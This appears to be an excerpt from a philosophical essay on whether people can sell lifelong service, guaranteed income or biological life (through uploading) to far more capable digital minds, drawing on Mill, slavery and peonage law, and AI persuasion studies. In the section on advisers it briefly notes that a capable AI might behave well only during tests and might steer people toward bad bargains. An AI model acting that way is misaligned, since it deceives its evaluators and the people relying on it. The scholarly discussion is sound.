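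Monastic vows look more like the service contract, because a monk promises lifelong obedience. In medieval England, royal officers could arrest a runaway monk and return him to his monastery. Modern secular courts don't force monks to return, so a monk who stays is still choosing to stay, and Mill's presumption applies to him. The Catholic Church also gives people time to reflect by requiring at least a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows before they take lifelong vows, and it can release them from lifelong vows.

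| Arrangement | How long it lasts | What happens if the person leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | Until either side ends it | She may owe compensation, but nobody can force her to work. |
| Lifelong monastic vow | For life | Her church may disapprove, but secular courts will not send her back. |
| Military enlistment | A fixed number of years | The authorities can arrest and punish her. |
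| Frederick's slavery contract | Up to about five years, renewable | The master can bring her back by force until the term ends. |
| Service contract | For life | The digital mind can have her brought back at any age. |

Another objection is that Mill ranks a woman's future freedom above her present choice. If she wants to sign at thirty, the ban stops her in order to protect options she may want at fifty. But she can still obey the digital mind for as long as she wants. She loses only the power to bind her later self and the higher price a buyer would pay for that commitment.

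*Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism* (Fuchs, 2001) discusses the related charge that Mill claims to be a utilitarian but really treats personal autonomy as the greatest good. If Mill did, his argument would do little to persuade a mother who cared more about her children's future than about her own autonomy. The point about evidence avoids this problem, because even someone who cares only about well-being has reason to worry about an arrangement that a person cannot leave when it makes her miserable.

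Frederick defends voluntary slavery but rejects lifelong contracts. He thinks people have to discover what kind of life will fulfil them, and can do so only by trying one out and learning from their mistakes. Some people might flourish under another's command. One might take pride in faultless service, while another might find making decisions unbearable. A third might want to serve but know that she would quit when the work became hard. She would need someone to hold her to it, as an addict may need a clinic that ignores his pleas for drugs, and a right to leave at any moment would defeat her purpose. But none of these people can know that the life will still suit them in twenty years, and a permanent contract would trap anyone who turned out to be wrong.

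His solution is a contract that the master can enforce for a fixed term of up to about five years, after which the servant may renew it. The criminal law would forbid the master to kill the servant. He offers five years only as a suggestion, and forced obedience for that long could do serious harm. Still, his argument counts heavily against the service contract, because he believes slavery might be the best life for some people and yet finds a lifelong term indefensible.

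### Ellerman and Barnett on what can change hands

Ellerman objects to the contract itself, whatever its length. His 2010 article *Inalienable Rights* traces the idea to the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who held that a right is alienable only if its holder can actually transfer what the right concerns. A person can hand over a shovel for someone else to dig with, but she cannot hand over her judgement, because she will go on forming her own opinions whatever she has signed.

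Ellerman applies this to responsibility. If a master and a servant rob a bank together, the court convicts both. The servant cannot plead that he had sold his actions to the master, because he chose to obey. Ellerman argues that the facts are the same when the work is lawful. The servant is still a responsible person who cooperates with the master, but the law falsely treats him as an instrument the master uses, and counts his obedience as delivery of something he could never deliver. Ellerman considers a legal system's enforcement of such contracts a fraud on an institutional scale.

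This argument also rules out ordinary employment, since a person cannot transfer her agency for a day any more than for a lifetime. Ellerman accepts this conclusion and wants firms to become democratic organisations whose workers are members. Most people who oppose slavery contracts do not object to ordinary jobs, so they need a different argument. A human floor based on Ellerman's reasoning would also prevent people from taking ordinary jobs with digital employers.

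Frederick's reply to Rousseau is also an objection to Ellerman. The servant gives the master a right to direct her actions but keeps the power to disobey. People often give up a right while keeping the corresponding power. For example, a landlord who has let a flat has given up the right to walk in, though he may still have a key. Ellerman could answer that a tenant can enjoy the flat without the landlord's help, while a master gets nothing unless the servant decides to act. That difference is important, but it does not explain why the servant could not owe the master those decisions.

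A second weakness in Ellerman's argument could become more serious as technology improves. Block points out that a person can already destroy her own will with a lobotomy, and he mentions the libertarian lawyer Stephan Kinsella's suggestion that someone might one day invent a "zombie" pill that turns people into automatons. If agency is inalienable only because nobody can transfer it, it would stop being inalienable once technology made the transfer possible. A highly capable digital mind might design an implant that made a woman carry out its commands, and Ellerman's argument would then fail when she most needed protection. Barnett considers such procedures and says that a promise to undergo one should be unenforceable. If someone underwent one anyway, he thinks that she might have committed a kind of suicide without dying, and that the master would become legally responsible for her as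 a guardian.

In Barnett's view, a contract transfers rights from one person to another. Rights over things such as land or money can be transferred, but the right to control one's own body and actions cannot, because the control stays with the person. This limits the remedy for a broken promise. If a singer refuses to perform, the theatre may claim money from her but may not make her sing, because the right she transferred was a right to payment if she did not perform.

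Block objects that rights and abilities are different. A sleeping man cannot resist an attacker, yet he has the same right against attack as when he is awake. Barnett claims only that some of our rights cannot pass to others, not that rights depend on strength. But he still has to explain why a right must stay with a person because an ability does, and Ellerman faces the same difficulty.

Barnett has another argument that does not depend on this. He doubts that people would often agree to give up control of their lives without some fraud, pressure or mistake, and he argues that wrongly enforcing such an agreement would do enormous harm. Block replies that by this reasoning the state could ban marriage, since about half of marriages end in divorce. Block's example helps Barnett, because the law can tolerate many bad choices if people are able to leave, as divorce lets them leave a mistaken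 marriage.

Barnett's remedy has a danger of its own when the price is very high. Suppose the digital mind pays the woman's family $10 million for fifty years of service, and she leaves after one. If a court ordered her to repay the money for the remaining forty-nine years, she would owe $9.8 million, which her family may have already spent. She would be legally free to go, but the digital mind could take everything she earned for the rest of her life, and it might offer to cancel the debt if she came back.

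### Who sold themselves, and on what terms

People in many societies have made such bargains. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* describes cases in which people sold or placed themselves or family members under others' control in conditions similar to slavery. Most scholars of slavery find the phrase "voluntary slavery" problematic because slavery is usually defined as involuntary.

The terms of permanent service varied. Roman law treated a free person over twenty as a slave if he let himself be sold in order to share the price. The rule may have been aimed at swindlers who planned to prove afterwards that they were free. *Why was Slavery Wrong?* discusses biblical law, which let a Hebrew servant due for release choose to remain with his master for ever. The seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf described a contract of perpetual servitude that required the master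 to support the servant for life, and the servant to work constantly and hand over whatever he gained. The English jurist William Blackstone compared lifelong service to an apprenticeship, which usually lasted seven years.

In the decade before the Civil War, six American states had laws that let free Black people voluntarily become slaves. Louisiana's 1859 law allowed them to choose their masters and become slaves for life. Southern states were also threatening to expel free Black residents, and some applicants would otherwise have had to leave enslaved spouses or children behind. Their consent is therefore weak evidence of whether people with decent alternatives would agree to enslavement.

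### How American law came to void such contracts

An American court had faced the problem a generation earlier. Mary Clark, a Black woman in Indiana, had signed a contract to work as a servant for twenty years, and she sued for release. Indiana's constitution prohibited involuntary servitude, but her employer argued that she had agreed to serve. In 1821 the state's supreme court freed her, reasoning that her wish to leave showed the service was now involuntary, whatever she had wanted when she signed.

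The Thirteenth Amendment banned slavery and involuntary servitude throughout the United States in 1865, except as punishment for a crime. Two years later, Congress passed the Peonage Act to end a system, then common in New Mexico, in which people worked off debts for their creditors. The act outlawed this arrangement even if the debtor had entered it voluntarily. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court explained that a debtor may agree to work off a debt but can break the agreement at any time. He may then have to pay damages, but no law can force him to keep working.

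Southern states got around this by treating a worker who left as a fraudster. In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, agreed to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, which it would recover by withholding $1.25 from his wages each month. He left after little more than a month. Alabama law allowed a jury to presume that he had intended to cheat the company from the start because he left without repaying the money. Another rule prevented him from testifying about his unspoken intentions. The court fined him $30 and costs, and because he did not pay, it sentenced him to 136 days of hard labour.

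The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Bailey v. Alabama* in 1911, by seven votes to two. It held that a state may punish genuine fraud but may not use a presumption of fraud to compel people to work off debts. Otherwise, any employer could evade the Thirteenth Amendment by paying workers a small advance. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that if a labour contract is lawful, a state may give people an extra reason to keep it by punishing those who break it. His argument is coherent, but it would allow a worker's body to serve as security for a loan.

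*United States v. Reynolds* (1914) shows how quickly such debts could grow. A man named Ed Rivers owed $58.75 in fines and court costs for petty theft. A farmer paid the bill, and Rivers agreed to work for him for almost ten months at $6 a month. When he left, an Alabama court fined him one cent for breaking the contract but added $87.05 in costs. Another employer paid this in return for fourteen and a half months of work. The Supreme Court struck down this system too. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), which concerned a $5 advance in Florida, the Court added that a worker's defence against bad pay and treatment is the right to change employers.

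Under these decisions, the service contract would be unenforceable in the United States. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude no matter who imposes it, so the contract would fail even though the master was a digital mind and the woman had signed willingly. A digital mind that paid her family in advance would risk losing its money if she changed her mind. The cases also support limiting how much it could recover, since a debt of $15 was enough to threaten Bailey's freedom and a debt of $9.8 million could make it far harder for the woman to leave.

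### Whether a digital master is different

A human master's death is one of the few events that might free a servant, but a digital master might live indefinitely. Better medicine could also lengthen the servant's life, so that a contract she signed at thirty, expecting to serve for fifty years, might bind her for three hundred. Such a long term would make Frederick's argument from human fallibility much stronger, because she would have far more time to regret her choice.

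The master may not stay the same either. Its developers could modify it, or it could modify or copy itself. She promised to obey a particular digital mind, perhaps because of its patience and good judgement, but the contract does not let her leave if an update changes those qualities.

A digital master could also control her far more closely than a human one. Human masters sleep, lose interest and have other things to do, so even slaves usually had some part of the day to themselves. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would have over sixteen minutes of its own time to consider each second of hers. It could tell her what to say in every conversation and notice at once if she said something else. She would still have free will, so Frederick's answer to Rousseau would stand, but she would have almost nothing left to decide. Such close control would also make it harder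 for her to find out that another life would suit her better. The doubts about whether she could freely renew even a five-year contract are part of the wider problem of consent between unequal minds.

The best reason to think a digital master might be acceptable is that it could be exceptionally kind. A person who sold herself to a master that always gave her wise advice and never punished her might live better than she would alone. Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, whose view Dahl and Nexø summarise, would still call her unfree. They hold that a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes with him, because the master could do so with impunity. The slave knows this and adjusts his behaviour to keep the master content.

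Even if the digital mind is certain never to abuse its power, whether the possibility of interference matters depends on what makes that certain. If the only safeguard is the digital mind's good character, the woman depends on that character for the rest of her life. If a court or some other outside mechanism would stop the abuse, she has protection that the contract as written did not give her. A right to leave is a simple form of such protection.

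A kind master would also lose little by granting the right to leave. If the woman came to hate her life and the digital mind cared about her, it would let her go anyway, so the right makes a difference only when the master would refuse. The one exception is a servant who wants to be held to her plans through moments of weakness, and a waiting period would help her. If she had to repeat her request after thirty days, she could not leave in a fit of temper, but she could not be held for life against her settled wishes.

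### What the arguments protect

Mill's argument and Frederick's point about fallibility together give the most secure reason to make one part of the human floor, a person's control over her own agency, inalienable. That control includes the power to leave a master and to decide where she lives, what work she does and whom she sees. These arguments do not depend on the disputed claim that agency cannot be transferred, and they allow her to accept guidance or take a demanding job for as long as she wishes.

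They give no comparable protection to income and resources. A woman who sells her guaranteed income can still choose her work and friends and change her plans. Hutcheson counted goods as plainly alienable, and Barnett says the same of most things outside the person. Mill's exception for contracts about money suggests that the investment fund could hold her to the sale even if she regretted it.

The two kinds of protection are connected when a person is very poor. A woman who has sold her income and lost her business may have the right to leave a harsh employer but no other way to get food. Barnett suggests in a note that duties to oneself might justify a limited form of bankruptcy law, and he cites a proposal to distinguish the assets a debtor needs for subsistence from the rest. That reasoning could protect enough income for a person to leave a master. It would not stop her from selling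 a quadrillionth of the universe if she had enough to live on without it.

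## Whether consent is valid when the other party is far more capable

Mill's and Frederick's objections to lifelong service apply however well a woman understood the contract. But even if she may sell income that she does not need for subsistence, the sale should bind her only if she validly consented to it. Humans may rarely be able to give valid consent when they bargain with minds far more capable than their own.

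### Four conditions of valid consent

Lawyers and ethicists usually set four conditions for valid consent. The person must be competent, meaning she can understand and weigh the decision. She must have the relevant information. Nobody may coerce her, for instance by threatening to hurt her if she refuses. And nobody may manipulate her by bypassing her judgement, as a salesman does when he lies or stirs up panic.

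The woman in the income sale is competent, even if the digital minds that run the fund are a thousand times better at finance. Competence is a threshold, so a patient can consent to an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it. But the surgeon has a duty to act in the patient's interests. The fund wants to buy the woman's income cheaply, so she has less reason than the patient to rely on what she is told.

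The condition about information is harder to meet. She knows the terms of the sale but not what her income is worth. If she lives to ninety, she gives up sixty years of payments for a lump sum equal to twenty. That is a good price if she can safely earn 5% a year after inflation, because the lump sum would then yield the same income for ever. If she can earn only 2%, she would need about thirty-five years' worth to replace what she sold. The income's value also depends on whether the legislature will raise it as the economy grows. The fund may forecast all this much better than she can, and in ordinary commerce a buyer can usually keep his research to himself. Forcing the fund to publish its forecasts would help only if she could check them.

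### Threats, offers and the baseline

The fund does not seem to coerce her, because it makes an offer, not a threat. However, the entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that threats and offers can have the same form, in which one person will do something if and only if the other does something. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug. The two proposals differ in their baseline, the situation we compare them with. Someone who refuses the robber ends up worse off than if they had never met, while someone who refuses the drug company is no worse off than before.

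Nozick showed in 1969 that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on the baseline used to judge it. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him one beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes this proposal a threat. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer relies on the moral baseline. In his view, a proposal coerces someone if the proposer would respond to her refusal by making her worse off than she ought to be, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

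The income sale is not coercive by Wertheimer's test, because a woman who refuses keeps the income she is entitled to. *Payment in challenge studies* uses the same test to argue that paying volunteers to join medical studies does not coerce them, since they can still decline.

This answer depends on the floor working properly. Suppose the fund has bought so much housing that the guaranteed income no longer covers her rent, and the fund then offers her a lump sum. The philosopher David Zimmerman discusses a similar case, in which a destitute man on an island can work only for an employer who stops anyone from building boats to leave. A tiny wage improves the man's position, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the employer is keeping him from something better. One could reply that blocking the boats is coercive and that the offer merely exploits this coercion. Either way, the fund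 could not treat her signature as proof that she chose freely.

Joan McGregor, another philosopher, thinks it does not matter who caused the desperation. She argues that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if it controls whether the weaker party suffers a serious harm and takes advantage of that party having nowhere else to turn. A working floor answers both concerns, because a person who turns down the fund still has a home and enough to eat. A regulator could therefore test for coercion by checking whether people who refuse such offers still have everything the floor guarantees.

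### An unfair share of the gain

A sale can be free of coercion and still be exploitative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and explains that the victim may gain from the deal. In John Locke's example, the captain of a ship in distress needs an anchor that normally costs £100. A seller who charges him £5,000 acts unjustly, even though the captain would rather pay than lose his ship.

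Locke held that a fair price was the going market rate. That standard would not help the woman much if all the buyers were digital minds and few of them competed. Suppose her income is worth 1 unit to her and 120 units to the fund. If the fund pays her 2 units, she gains 1 and the fund gains 118. The floor does not prevent this, because someone who has no need to sell can still get an unfair price.

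*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* discusses a puzzle about such cases. The fund does nothing wrong if it never contacts her, so it is unclear how making an offer that she accepts and that leaves her better off could be worse. One answer is that people who cooperate owe each other a fair division of the gain, even if they had no duty to cooperate. But this supports making the fund pay more rather than banning the deal, which would deprive her of even the small gain.

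### Offers that are too good to refuse

Critics of large payments often make a different complaint, which they call undue inducement: a payment can be so attractive that it distorts the decision to accept it. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this worry in medical research. Money might make volunteers misjudge the risks of a trial, tempt them to hide an illness that makes the trial dangerous for them, or be irresistible to people who do not want to take part.

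Al and colleagues reject the first version because experiments suggest that large payments do not change how people see risks and may even make them more cautious. They rely mainly on the third, that someone who needs money may enrol against her own preference, which they think makes her decision less voluntary. They would provisionally limit incentives to 100 euros, on top of expenses and compensation for the volunteer's time, but they concede that little empirical research has examined how incentives affect voluntariness.

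Their argument is more convincing about need than about large sums in general. Suppose a neighbour offers $10 million for a house worth $300,000. The owner loves the house, but she sells it and tells her friends she could not refuse. She had an excellent reason to sell, and acting on an excellent reason is not a loss of freedom. If it were, people would become less free whenever someone made them a better offer. Feinberg's theory of coercion comes close to accepting this result, because it measures coercion by the pressure on a person's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this result among the theory's apparently troubling implications. *Compensation for cures* argues that if volunteers understand the risks, experts do not need to decide how much money is too much.

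An offer can be too good to refuse freely in two situations. In one, the person urgently needs the money and has no other way to get it, which a working income floor should prevent. In the other, the offer makes someone act against a decision they still endorse, as a free drink might for a recovering alcoholic. Most people who sell income for a high price would be in neither situation.

High payments can still lower the quality of consent by changing who accepts. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) paid laboratory subjects to take a gamble that was equally likely to cost them nothing or slightly more than the largest payment on offer. Before deciding, subjects could check a list of additions. If most of them were correct, the gamble would cost nothing. Raising the payment fivefold increased acceptance by just under 15 percentage points when the list had 25 additions,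 but by over 45 points when it had 100. The subjects who found checking hardest responded most strongly to the money. Those with the lowest scores on cognitive tasks were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be disappointed than those with the highest.

The income sale requires forecasts far harder than addition. A very high offer might therefore attract many of the people least able to tell what they are giving up, even if it distorts nobody's judgement.

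### Losing a bargain without noticing

A small experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that people may not notice when a more capable party gets the better of them. If they don't notice, they won't know to complain or to refuse to deal with it again.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market it ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the agents differed.

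The stronger agents got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the average price was $20.05. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

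Afterwards, the employees rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily have arisen by chance.

This was a low-stakes pilot with volunteers who worked for an AI company, and only 52 of them finished the survey. A difference of $2.50 may have been too small for them to care about, whereas a person selling a lifetime's income would probably examine the price more closely. The result is still a warning for any rule that relies on sellers to report unfair treatment, because a seller might be satisfied with her sale if she doesn't know what a better agent would have obtained.

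### Persuasion by a more capable mind

The fund could also change what she wants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

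The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The "tournament performers" below came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in an earlier persuasion contest. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
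|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

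The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

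When the other party is far more capable, manipulation is hard to recognise. Giving someone facts and arguments is normally the clearest way to respect her judgement, but if she cannot tell true claims from false ones, being deceived may feel the same to her as being informed.

The experiments involved text conversations between strangers, with little at stake, and nobody tried to talk participants into giving up something valuable. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This fading is reassuring about opinions, but it makes permanent contracts look more dangerous. If the fund talks a woman into selling her income, the sale still binds her even if her enthusiasm fades within months.

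### Engineered consent in both directions

Bostrom and Shulman raise similar doubts on behalf of AIs. They hold that nobody should make an AI capable of informed consent work without that consent. But they think consent may fail to protect even an AI as intelligent as a human adult, because a developer could design it to be eager for miserable work and then ask whether it agrees. Also, if one AI in a million would accept terrible terms, it could copy itself until it filled every job, and every copy would have consented.

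They also think that powerful AIs may find humans easy to persuade, and that future neurotechnology could control human motives directly. A person might agree to a change in her motives without foreseeing its drawbacks, and the change might stop her from wanting to reverse it. They suggest that humans may need guardian AIs and stricter standards for informed consent when dealing with highly persuasive systems. They also suggest limiting people's exposure to such systems and restricting their deployment at first. One possible limit is on an AI's speed, but Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, so a speed limit would reduce the danger without removing it.

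Consent is weak evidence that a bargain serves someone if the party that benefits also produced the consent. This applies whether a company trains an AI to welcome bad terms or a fund talks a woman into selling. It would therefore be hard to justify protecting only the human, especially if the AI had equal moral status.

A court could compare the woman's decision with the wishes she had before the fund approached her. A mind designed to be willing has no earlier wishes, so a court would have to look at how its life goes. Humans also do not face the danger of copying in the same form, since nobody can duplicate the most compliant person. But a fund that could talk to all eight billion people would find the 8,000 most compliant, or one in every million.

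### Whether a trusted adviser would solve the problem

More capable minds could also improve human consent. People already sign mortgages and software licences they have not read. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could serve as an "epistemic prosthesis" to help people learn what is true and foresee the results of their choices. An AI adviser could tell the woman what her income is worth under different interest rates and how often businesses like hers fail. It could also check the fund's claims and ask other funds to bid. She might then understand the sale better than most people understand their mortgages.

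This would work only if the adviser were roughly as capable as the buyer. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and did not notice. A rich buyer could afford better AI than an ordinary seller, so a society that allowed these sales might have to give every seller a first-rate adviser, much as legal aid gives defendants lawyers.

The adviser would also have to be loyal. If it earned a commission from the fund, or its developer owned part of the fund, it might steer her towards selling. Removing conflicts of interest might not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman point out that making a highly capable AI honest may first require solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

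Even if the adviser were loyal, the woman would need some way to know it, but an AI capable of strategic thinking might behave well only during tests. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that ordinary people could rely on chains of trust. She might trust a consumer body whose experts had inspected one adviser, while her brother trusted a university that had inspected another. If the two advisers agreed, both siblings would have some reason to believe them.

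Bostrom and Shulman also describe a way for unequal parties to agree on a treaty bot. The less capable party designs it and the more capable party inspects it, so the weaker side does not have to search a stronger mind's design for hidden traps. Humans could build advisers in the same way and let the fund inspect them. This would fail if humans could not build an adviser good enough to judge the deal.

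Even a trustworthy adviser would have great influence over her, because if it can defeat the fund's arguments, it can probably also talk her into whatever it thinks best. It would need to explain the choice and correct false claims while leaving the decision to her. It also could not tell her for certain what she will care about at sixty, and that uncertainty was Frederick's reason for rejecting lifelong contracts.

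### Stricter procedure or inalienability

Doubts about consent cannot by themselves show that a right is inalienable, because an inalienable right cannot be sold even by someone who is well informed. Proof that a seller was misinformed invalidates only that sale. For example, if a court cancels a sale that a man made while drunk, he can still sell once he is sober. Defective consent is therefore a reason to try stricter procedures first, such as independent advice, limits on sales conversations and time to reconsider.

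Procedural safeguards work only if someone can distinguish good consent from bad. Suppose 1,000 people sell their guaranteed incomes. The 900 who understand the deal each gain the equivalent of one year's income, and the 100 who don't each go 40 years without support. The gains add up to 900 years of income and the losses to 4,000. If no official can identify the 100 in advance, banning all the sales does less harm than allowing them. But if good advisers reduced the number of mistaken sellers to 20, the gains would be 980 years and the losses 800, and the ban would do more harm than good.

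Such a ban would look just like inalienability to someone who wanted to sell. But its justification would depend on how well people could detect bad consent, and would disappear if they became good enough at it. Better advisers alone would not make a right saleable if it were inalienable for the reasons Mill and Frederick gave.

The argument for a ban also depends on whether mistakes are permanent. If courts could restore a mistaken seller's income after three years, the original 100 would lose 300 years of income, well below the 900 that the others gained. For the income sale, defective consent is a reason to require strict procedures and a way to undo the deal, and a reason for a ban only while these are unavailable. It is a much stronger reason to forbid a trade that no court can reverse, such as one that destroys the seller's brain.

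## Giving up biological life in exchange for being uploaded

Uploading is the hardest of the four trades to undo, because the company's scan destroys the woman's brain. She hopes to wake up as the upload. If she does, she has changed her body and may need a new version of the protections she signed away. Otherwise, she has agreed to die, and the company has created a new person who remembers signing her contract.

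### How someone might become an upload

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three procedures. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and replace them one at a time, until nothing biological is left. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the brain without harming it, so the original person lives on alongside the upload. The upload bargain uses the destructive method, which many people expect to become possible first.

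Uploading is not close for humans. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), scientists have complete maps of neural connections only for small animals such as roundworms and fruit flies. The largest human sample mapped in such detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

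Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which may reproduce only the behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably make something up. If a company destroyed her brain and delivered this model, it would have killed her under any serious theory of survival. Her friends might not notice the difference, so a court could not rely on their impressions to decide whether the company had fulfilled the contract.

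### Whether she would survive

The woman survives as an upload only if the upload is conscious and is her. Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious too.

Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He imagines replacing a man's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, so that the man behaves as before and keeps saying he is conscious. If the man ends up without consciousness, it must have vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way. A sudden loss is hard to believe because replacing one neuron would have to cause it. Fading is also hard to believe, because the man might come to see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that the man most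 likely stays conscious throughout.

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the woman, just as a perfect duplicate would be if she were still alive. Chalmers gives one argument for each side. In the first, a company scans Dave without harming him and creates a digital copy. Most people would say that the surviving man, BioDave, is Dave and the copy, DigiDave, is not. But DigiDave would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed Dave's brain, and it is hard to see how a death could turn a copy into the original. By this argument, destructive uploading kills the person being uploaded.

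Suppose that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month. He seems to survive each replacement, including the hundredth, which leaves his brain wholly artificial. If he can survive this over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours or minutes. Replacing his whole brain at once looks like a faster version of the same process, which suggests that he would survive destructive uploading.

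Both arguments have gaps. One theory holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. On that theory, DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone, although this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. As for the other argument, Dave may survive gradual replacement because of its intermediate stages, which an instant scan leaves out. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends a view of this kind, based on immanent causation, the process by which a thing's earlier states produce its own later ones. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that they would also survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it.

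Bostrom and Shulman are more optimistic. They compare uploading to waking from a coma, and they propose that a digital mind moved from one computer to another can get everything it should want from survival. They present both ideas as tentative and do not argue for them at length.

The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that identity is what people should care about. Chalmers recounts Parfit's example of a person whose two brain hemispheres end up working in separate bodies. The original person cannot be identical to both, because they are two different people. But each continues his mental life, and Parfit thought that this continuity, which he called relation R, is what matters. If he was right, the woman can ask whether her memories, plans and character will continue in the right way, without settling whether the upload is strictly her.

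Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. This view makes giving up biological life for an upload more attractive, but it complicates the law. After a non-destructive scan, both the biological Dave (BioDave) and the digital one (DigiDave) would be psychologically continuous with the original Dave. Both could then claim his house and his share of the protections guaranteed to humans.

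Philosophers as a group are more pessimistic than Chalmers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which about 1,000 philosophers considered whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death or survival. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and the rest gave other answers.

### A bet that she cannot take back

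Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that uncertainty about whether an upload would be conscious makes uploading irrational for most people. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Outsiders think he understands the language. Searle concluded that computers likewise handle symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, an upload has no conscious mind.

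Without claiming that Searle is right, Agar imagines someone who is 80% confident that computers can think and should therefore acknowledge a 20% chance that uploading would kill her. If she refuses, she lives whether or not computers can think, and she can still have any improvements that leave her brain intact. If she uploads, she may gain a far longer and more intelligent life, or she may die.

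Agar suspected that most philosophers of mind would be hostile to Searle's argument, but in the 2020 survey 67.1% of respondents said that the room in Searle's story does not understand Chinese, and only 17.8% said that it does. Someone can give the first answer without agreeing that no computer could be conscious. More respondents accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious (39.2%) than rejected it (26.8%), but doubt about computer consciousness is still too common to ignore.

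The rewards of uploading could be enormous, but Agar thinks they would matter less to someone deciding whether to upload than their size suggests. Most people would not swap a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, a long and healthy biological life would satisfy most of that person's present desires. Radical enhancement might even take some of those desires away. A mother, for example, might be as horrified to think that she will stop caring about her children as to think that she will be unable to protect them.

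In his reply, *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that people cannot avoid every risk of death, because too many ordinary actions carry one. He also thinks that Agar overstates the risk of uploading. The first objection works against a rule that forbids taking any risk, but crossing a road is far less dangerous than a 20% chance of death. Agar's argument therefore depends on the size of the risk and on what the person would give up by refusing to upload.

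Suppose the woman is forty and expects fifty more good years. The company offers her 500 years as an upload, and she values every year equally, whether biological or digital. If she has Agar's 80% chance of surviving the upload, uploading now gives her an expected 0.8 × 500 = 400 years, compared with 50 if she never uploads. But if the offer stays open, she could live for fifty years first and upload at ninety, which gives her an expected 50 + 400 = 450 years.

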